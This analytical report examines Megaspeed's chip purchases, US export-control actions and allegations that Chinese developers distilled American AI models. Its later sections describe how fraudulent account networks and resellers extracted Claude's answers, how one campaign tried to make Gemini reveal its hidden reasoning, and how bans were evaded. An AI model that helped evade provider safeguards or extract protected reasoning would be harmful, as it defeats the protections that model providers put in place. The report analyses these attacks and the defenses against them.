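Much more is public about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware and sold computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate it in October 2025. His office's press release, carried by swark.today as *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned cloud company, and put its purchases of American chips in the billions of dollars. The outcome could depend on who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers needed a license for every advanced chip they delivered after 17 November 2023, whoever used the chips afterwards. Otherwise, they could generally sell to it in Singapore or Malaysia without one.

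On 1 December 2026 Reuters described 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover $13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's copy of the report, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Megaspeed probably spent less than that on chips. The total includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it could count both a customer's deposit and the purchase it paid for. The approvals also show only that managers agreed to the deals, and the machines may have arrived late or not at all.

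Aivres Systems, a California server manufacturer that supplied Megaspeed, has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an $804 million order for GB300 systems from an Inspur-linked supplier. Nvidia told Reuters that it had no plans to supply Aivres and was finishing its checks on the company. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters.

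Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. A Blackwell server with eight chips costs roughly half a million dollars, so these were more likely cabinets of 72 chips, which sell for between $3 million and $4 million. If so, and if the two entries do not overlap, Apex reserved about 76,000 chips. If each chip matches the B200, their combined processing power is more than 200 times the threshold BIS set for rentals in November 2026.

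Public filings support a financial link between Alibaba and Megaspeed. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged specified computing and network equipment to Apex in June 2024. The pledge, still active on 11 November 2026, gives Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. In May 2026, the short-seller Culper Research alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases with billions of dollars passed through Apex. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its allegation alone would be weak evidence. But the filings confirm the pledge, and the internal records contain sums of the size that Culper alleged.

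This arrangement bears on whether suppliers exported the chips for a Chinese company. BIS now maintains that such exports already required a license before November 2026. A customer that advances billions of dollars for specified machines, and can claim equipment if the operator defaults, looks more like a buyer than a renter. In Alibaba's favor, large cloud customers often pay for capacity in advance, and those that pay a deposit have good reason to ask for security. If BIS's reading is right and the chips were for Alibaba, the suppliers needed a license even if Apex never took possession of the chips.

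In the records, Reuters found no named end users and no sign that hardware reached China. Even the link to Alibaba does not show that anyone trained a Qwen model on these chips, because Alibaba also needs computing power for its shopping sites and cloud business.

### The inquiry and the inspection

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement dated 16 November and published the next day. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took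 the lead in a criminal investigation.

Nvidia's "no sell" listing was the company's own decision and could have been a precaution. The listing would not necessarily stop a server maker from reselling Nvidia chips, which is presumably why investigators asked about indirect sales.

The inspection could have produced much stronger evidence if agents compared the serial numbers of the chips they found with Nvidia's sales records. Missing chips would suggest diversion, while a complete match would make smuggling unlikely but leave open who was using the chips remotely. The departments did not disclose what the agents found, how many chips they counted, or whether anyone checked the data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that appear in Megaspeed's internal records.

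Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting. One explanation, which unnamed sources gave to reporters, is that Commerce paused its work later in 2025 at the Justice Department's request. This account appears in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline built from official documents and press reports. An unnamed Commerce official also alleged that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Singapore's government asked the United States for help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance".

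By 1 December 2026, US prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls. It also says that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

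### Seven companies on the Entity List

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on the afternoon of 23 November 2026 (24 November in Asia). 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the companies by country. Megaspeed International, Apex and Swiftdata are under Singapore, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International are under Malaysia, and Megaspeed (Thailand) is under Thailand.

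The legal test for a listing is much lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted, is acting or may well act against American national security or foreign policy interests. For the seven companies, BIS relied on future risk, citing a "significant risk" that they were helping, or would help, to divert advanced chips and similar products to unauthorized users or uses. Bot Mutiny notes that the rule does not claim that anyone had proved a diversion. BIS also did not describe a particular shipment, name a recipient or set out who owns the seven companies, according to 日本時事新聞. It is unclear from the rule's wording whether officials have stronger evidence that they are holding back for the criminal case or acted on suspicion.

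The notice still contains some facts that others can check. BIS listed the same three addresses for Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, including unit B0342 in a commercial complex in Johor. MSFusion has an address at unit B0341. BIS also listed "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies. This fits Cotton's account of Megaspeed's origins, but a former name does not show who owned the company when the chips arrived.

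At least one entry is disputed. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry found no record of PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, as a company, data center operator or data center tenant in Malaysia. The dispute has little practical effect because the restrictions apply to the company itself, but it is a reason not to rely on the notice for where companies operate.

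Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything covered by the export regulations, from AI servers to ordinary components, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Goods already on their way on 23 November could still arrive under the old terms until 23 December. A committee of several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously, so a company listed by mistake may find it hard to get off.

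Alibaba rejected the designation of Apex, saying that Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, confirmed that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and said he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

### The data center in Johor

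The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. YTL's subsidiary YTL Power denied helping China obtain the chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and American trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

The report and the denial can both be accurate. If Speedmatrix owned the chips, kept them in Johor and let Alibaba's engineers use them remotely, Alibaba would have gained computing power without any chip entering China, and YTL would have supplied only the building and electricity. Such a rental was generally lawful at the time, unless suppliers had sold the chips "for" Alibaba, as BIS now interprets that word, or Speedmatrix's ultimate parent was Chinese.

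Malaysian officials visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied and described the visits as routine monitoring. Inspectors can count cabinets and read serial numbers, but they would need customer contracts, bills or network logs to learn who runs programs on the machines. Speedmatrix and Alibaba would hold those records, and YTL might not have access to them.

### The allegation against Moonshot

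In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model. In the same statement, it alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand.

Even if both claims are true, only the purchase would clearly amount to evading the controls. If Moonshot took ownership of GB300 servers without a license, someone almost certainly broke the rules, wherever the seller delivered them. Using another company's servers in Thailand resembles the Johor arrangement and was generally lawful in July 2026, although the contract and the history of the servers' purchase could change that.

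They would also need different evidence. An invoice, a delivery record or a serial number traced to a Moonshot site could confirm the purchase. Investigators would need the operator's customer records for the Thai servers. Megaspeed's internal records include a GB300 order and projects in Thailand, but they don't provide this evidence. The order was Megaspeed's own, and Reuters found no end users in the records, so any link between that order and Moonshot is speculation.

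Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, which lists only H800s, does not refute the allegation either, because it dates from 2025 and concerns an earlier model. A similar report on K3 or K3.1 Pro that gave the type, number and location of the chips would be more relevant, though it would still be Moonshot's own account.

### Smuggling cases in court

Criminal cases provide the strongest evidence that banned chips have reached China. According to the joint statement of November 2026, seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration have been accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

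Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to court documents that the Justice Department released that December, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. Hsu's company received more than $50 million from China. They falsified shipping papers to hide the goods and their destination, so an analyst who relied on customs data would have missed or misread the shipments.

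In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York brought a larger case, charging three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to divert them to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors, a tactic that could defeat a quick visual check. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

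Neither case shows which AI developer, if any, got the chips. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant exported controlled goods without a license, which they can do without tracing the goods to a training run. The cases therefore support the claim that chips are smuggled on a large scale, but they are weak evidence for claims about DeepSeek or Moonshot in particular.

### How many chips

Most smuggling never reaches a court, so researchers have to estimate the total. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because they relied heavily on public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much of the trade those reports capture. Their estimate predates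 most Blackwell deliveries.

Renting may have supplied about as much computing power as smuggling. Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, seems to have reserved about 76,000 Blackwell chips from Megaspeed. Those chips would have the processing power of about 173,000 H100s, which is more than smugglers moved to China in 2024, by the middle estimate, if the smuggled chips were mostly H100s or weaker models. This comparison assumes that the reserved systems were 72-chip cabinets and that Megaspeed delivered them all. The orders also date from both 2024 and 2025, while the smuggling estimate covers only 2024, and smuggling totals for later years may be much higher.

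## What American AI companies found in their account logs

Several American developers have supported their accusations of unauthorized distillation with account logs, which record who used their models, from where and for what.

### Who may use American models

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use the models hosted in data centers outside China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some people in China reach ChatGPT or Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

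Anthropic's terms excluded China too, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic barred this on 4 September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. OpenAI had already limited sales to China by location, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's change the first such limit by an American AI company. The new element was the ownership test, which is similar to one BIS uses for chips.

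Many people in China still want these models, and transfer stations sell access to them. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, sellers offer access openly on Chinese shopping platforms, and the leading reseller of Claude has recorded more than 50,000 transactions. One large transfer station claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, though this is advertising and proves little about those companies. It also lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses, which suggests that bans are routine in the business.

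### Microsoft, OpenAI and Google

Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. After DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization, according to a later Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Given the timing, the data could have contributed to R1, but the public accounts don't include the number of requests or the evidence for the link to DeepSeek.

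OpenAI went further in a letter to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026, writing that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions by using outside routing services to hide where requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper, citing a Reuters report. APIs are designed to let code query a model, so the accusation depends on how OpenAI knows the code was meant for distillation. Press reports of the letter don't give the number of accounts or requests.

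Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

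In its report, Google attributed distillation attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any company or country. Others have since cited the report as though it accused Chinese companies. In testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that "have accused Chinese companies" of distillation attacks. Google's report supports the claim that unauthorized distillation is common, but it is not evidence against any Chinese developer.

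### Anthropic's first figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave the first counts for named companies. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer.

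Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. The accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. The accounts asked Claude to work through reasoning tasks, grade answers against a scoring guide and rewrite politically sensitive questions so they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic attributed another 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, which came through hundreds of accounts and concerned coding, data analysis and the use of software tools. The metadata from those requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

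MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and tool use. As evidence, Anthropic cited technical links to the company and a match between the timing of the traffic and MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic was monitoring the traffic while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

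The links to individual staff members are the strongest of these findings, because they would be hard to explain if DeepSeek and Moonshot employees had not used Claude. The timing is weaker evidence. AI developers release models every few months, so a burst of traffic will often precede a launch, and ordinary programmers also switch to a new model on the day it appears. Anthropic says that in some cases other, unnamed companies saw the same actors on their platforms. This would be independent support if those companies published what they found.

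### Alibaba and the September report

In a letter to US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running a distillation campaign against Claude. It alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*) between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

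Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges for May to July. The two figures are compatible if traffic grew quickly. At least 122 million exchanges would have taken place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba in the meantime.

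The September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. Each daily average below is the count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Developer | February 2026 count | September 2026 count | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
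| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ too much for a precise comparison.

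Alibaba's requests contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba turned the results into supervised fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so answers from May to July cannot have been used to train those. The claim must be based on earlier traffic or refer to later releases.

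Z.AI used Claude largely to clean up reasoning text it had already collected, and also to grade its own models' answers. Xiaomi, the phone maker, replayed its users' conversations with its MiMo models through Claude to produce training material. Anthropic gives no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says that SenseTime bought stored conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a transfer station through a shell company. The station sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect those models' answers. That is plausible, but a reseller interested only in profit might offer the same selection.

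### Customers who received Claude's answers

The September report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers believed they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Anthropic says both companies also saved exchanges for training.

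Forwarding would have given customers better answers, saved the developers computing power and provided training examples based on real problems. The counts therefore combine distillation with answering customers' requests. If Moonshot forwarded requests at its ten-day rate for three months, they would account for fewer than 3 million of its 23 million exchanges. Anthropic gives no forwarding figure for DeepSeek, so an unknown share of its 12.1 million exchanges may have served customers. Comparing that total with DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in February would therefore overstate the growth in distillation.

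Some forwarded requests contained sensitive material. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was analyzing surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Another request exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic evidently examined the requests' content as well as the technical data around them, which makes its account of their purpose more credible.

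Outsiders could partly check this accusation using customers' own records. A customer who saved a DeepSeek model's replies in July 2026 could download the same model's weights, run the same requests and look for systematic differences between the two sets of replies.

The report gives less support to the White House's 22 July accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic writes that the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and its account of Moonshot mentions neither Fable nor Kimi K3. Only one distillation case in the report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and Anthropic describes Z.AI as the developer targeting Fable. The government may have other evidence, including records that Anthropic has not published.

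### What logs can and cannot show

CNAS sorts the evidence in logs into four kinds: what users ask for in their prompts, who holds and pays for the account, where the traffic comes from, and how the account is used over time. Transfer stations can disguise the last three by using other people's credentials, sending traffic through several countries and mixing it with unrelated requests. In February Anthropic described one network that did this with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The prompts are the hardest evidence to hide because they still have to reach the model in readable form.

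It is hard to tell from volume alone what the accounts were used for. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, and a programmer who uses one heavily can generate several hundred requests a day. At Alibaba's peak, 3,500 accounts made 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. A few thousand programmers could produce that much through ordinary work, and Alibaba employs over 100,000 people. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to build internal software and to research model designs. Such use would still violate the access terms, but it is not distillation.

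Evaluation can look similar too. Chinese developers often publish their models' test scores beside Claude's, and may test Claude themselves. Twenty tests of 1,000 questions each, with five attempts per question, produce 100,000 exchanges with many repeated instructions, a total close to DeepSeek's February count. Developers also use strong models to grade answers in evaluations, as they do in reinforcement learning.

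Anthropic says distillation stands out for its narrow range of valuable tasks, highly repetitive prompts and coordination across many accounts. A fixed instruction to write out the reasoning, repeated in millions of requests, fits this description well and is hard to explain as programming work. However, a transfer station can create a misleading pattern if it adds the same text to every customer's requests or if several developers share its accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to divide the traffic of individual accounts between companies, and it has not explained how it did this.

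CNAS suggests that the February campaigns might have been coordinated, because three companies used similar methods. Shared suppliers are a simpler explanation, and the September findings support it.

A provider's logs normally do not show whether a customer put an answer into a training set. They can show more when a developer's engineers also use Claude to help with training. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and that Z.AI used it to score and filter training data. Such requests are much better evidence of training than any count of exchanges. But Anthropic has published only descriptions of them, and even the full requests would not show how much the finished model improved.

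The counts can also be too low. A developer that buys stored conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, never appears in the logs as a customer. If a developer uses Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, that company holds the records, and its privacy promises may prevent it from sharing them with Anthropic.

### The counts in proportion

DeepSeek reported fine-tuning R1 on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with worked solutions. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February equal about 19% of that number, but they took place too late to have been used to train the original R1. Some were grading and rewriting tasks, so the number usable as reasoning examples may be far lower than 150,000.

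Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, made a similar point about the February post in the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He called 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantial experiment and expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He suspected that a small team had collected them without most colleagues knowing. His criticism applies to the February figure, but Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek is eighty times as large.

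Lambert considered the exchanges from the other two companies, MiniMax and Moonshot, more significant. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 130 to 325 billion tokens for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. Adding Moonshot's exchanges brings the total to between 160 and 410 billion, which he rounded to 150 to 400 billion. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for his institute's Olmo 3 model contained about 20 billion tokens. Lambert concluded that the Claude material could meaningfully improve a model's training after pretraining.

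The result depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. Coding agents usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so most tokens in a long session are repeats. If each exchange added only 1,000 tokens of new text from Claude, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, still about twice the 6.4 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimated for R1's fine-tuning set.

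CNAS used Lambert's total to argue that each of the three companies' shares would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would make each share 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, so one order of magnitude would be more accurate. The traffic was also far from equal. Under the same assumption about tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

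The same paper argues that distillation must be worthwhile because capable companies invest so much in it. The likely cost weakens this argument. Opus 4.6 was listed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens in total, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost between $8 million and $38 million before discounts, depending on the mix of input and output, and less if resellers used stolen credentials. A company of Alibaba's size could spend that much on an experiment with uncertain benefits.

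### Criticism, interests and replies

Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She also said that public information leaves the size of the benefit unclear, and she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the size of the benefit was still unclear, even after Anthropic's larger figures and a joint advisory by American agencies in September.

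Critics also say that OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in making these accusations because they compete with cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic has long lobbied for chip controls, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. Interconnects observes that the post puts DeepSeek first, although its count was by far the smallest, and attributes this to DeepSeek's fame in the United States. Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's own conduct. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training.

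Anthropic answers that it objects to secret, large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts, and it calls distillation itself a legitimate method. It also argues that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. In September 2025 an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ownership rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. These answers do not settle the complaint about the books, but that complaint has no bearing on whether the logs are accurate. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt how it chose and presented the figures than to suspect that it invented them. Cloud companies and rival laboratories see some of the same traffic and could contradict Anthropic.

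DeepSeek and its parent fund did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. In September 2025, DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge by telling *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used for pretraining could contain text generated by other companies' models. That reply was about R1 and OpenAI, so it does not address what DeepSeek did with Claude in 2026. A developer that wanted to rebut the newer findings could let an independent auditor examine its training data, and Anthropic could let the same auditor examine a sample of its logs.

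### How the companies defend their models

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious prompts and for coordination between accounts. It tries to trace accounts to an organization before acting, so it can ban a whole group at once. Users who seem to be reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity. Anthropic also exchanges technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud companies, although CNAS reports that uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law slows such cooperation.

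Other defenses make the answers less useful for training. Google and Anthropic show summaries instead of a model's full reasoning, and Google Threat Intelligence Group says some of its measures can reduce the performance of a student model trained on the answers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also limited how new API accounts can alter earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the hidden reasoning harder to extract.

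Toner warned that many possible stricter checks would probably flag legitimate activity too. A business that sends thousands of similar documents to a model for classification also produces large volumes of repetitive requests.

Anthropic's countermeasures have had mixed results so far. When it banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Z.AI stopped trying to learn cybersecurity skills from Fable after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because they considered those models' protections weaker.

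## What US agencies allege, and what can be checked

American officials have accused Chinese developers of unauthorized distillation since January 2025, and their accusations have become more specific. In September 2026, three security agencies published lists of the American models that each developer had allegedly copied from. Officials have not released most of the underlying evidence, but outsiders can test parts of the accusations against release dates, licenses and published training costs.

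### Congress and the White House memo

The House select committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* in April 2025. Much of it concerns the flow of users' data to China, censorship in the chatbot's answers and DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips. The committee also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation in training. It relied mainly on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had bypassed the company's safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added little evidence of its own. OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to the committee in February 2026. When the committee took testimony on the subject in April 2026, the witness Yusuf Mahmood also relied on accusations that American companies had already published.

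The White House memo of 23 April 2026 attributed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to foreign entities based mainly in China and said they involved tens of thousands of accounts. Lawfare, a website on national security law, quotes the memo alongside the companies' February disclosures, in which Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The memo's figure could be based on Anthropic's count. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memo, also argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios, he added that it can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

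### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3, which it had released the week before. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to build K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to do so.

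Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, argued on X that the accusation did not fit the timing. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the post and outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

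Xian's dates leave out Fable's first release. Anthropic offered the model to the public from 9 to 12 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). It then shut off all public access because the Commerce Department had ordered it to exclude foreign nationals, and it could not reliably check every user's nationality. The department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). K3's launch date is also in some doubt. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, a Chinese business news report, puts it in the early hours of 17 July in Beijing. K3 would therefore have launched more than five weeks after Fable's first release, and Moonshot could have used Fable for about three days in June and two weeks in July.

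Nobody could pretrain a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in that time. But developers mostly use a teacher model's answers after pretraining, in a stage that can be short. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of V3, or about two and a half hours on its 2,048 chips. K3 is much larger, and developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the same work may take weeks, but there could still have been time for a late round of fine-tuning. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot made about 250,000 requests to Claude a day between May and July. If a tenth of them had gone to Fable, two weeks would have produced 350,000 examples, a little under half the number DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The dates therefore rule out Moonshot building K3 from the start as a copy of Fable, but it could have used Fable to fine-tune a nearly finished model.

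Moonshot's more formal reply came the day before Kratsios's post, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, answered rumors that K3 was a small model distilled from others. He credited K3's performance to original work on the architecture and training method, including an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) that he said gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for undermining the returns on frontier research, conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance. Ball had no reason to flatter a competitor, so his concession is stronger evidence than Huang's claim.

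胡's *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* (2026), a commentary in China's official science newspaper, takes the same position and calls the accusation amateurish. It cites K3's place near the top of several rankings, Moonshot's detailed technical report and the American physicist Stephen Hsu, who described K3 as an original architecture built from scratch. This is good evidence that Moonshot can do more than copy, but it does not establish where the fine-tuning data came from, because a developer can invent a new architecture and still train it on Claude's answers. Neither Huang's statement nor Xian's post ruled that out.

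### The September advisory

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies allege that six Chinese developers made millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and extracted "billions of tokens", starting no later than late 2024.

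| Developer | Period | American models | Skills allegedly taken | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 previews and Grok 4 | Legal tasks, writing, question answering, agentic functions | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software engineering, mathematics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | K2, K3 |
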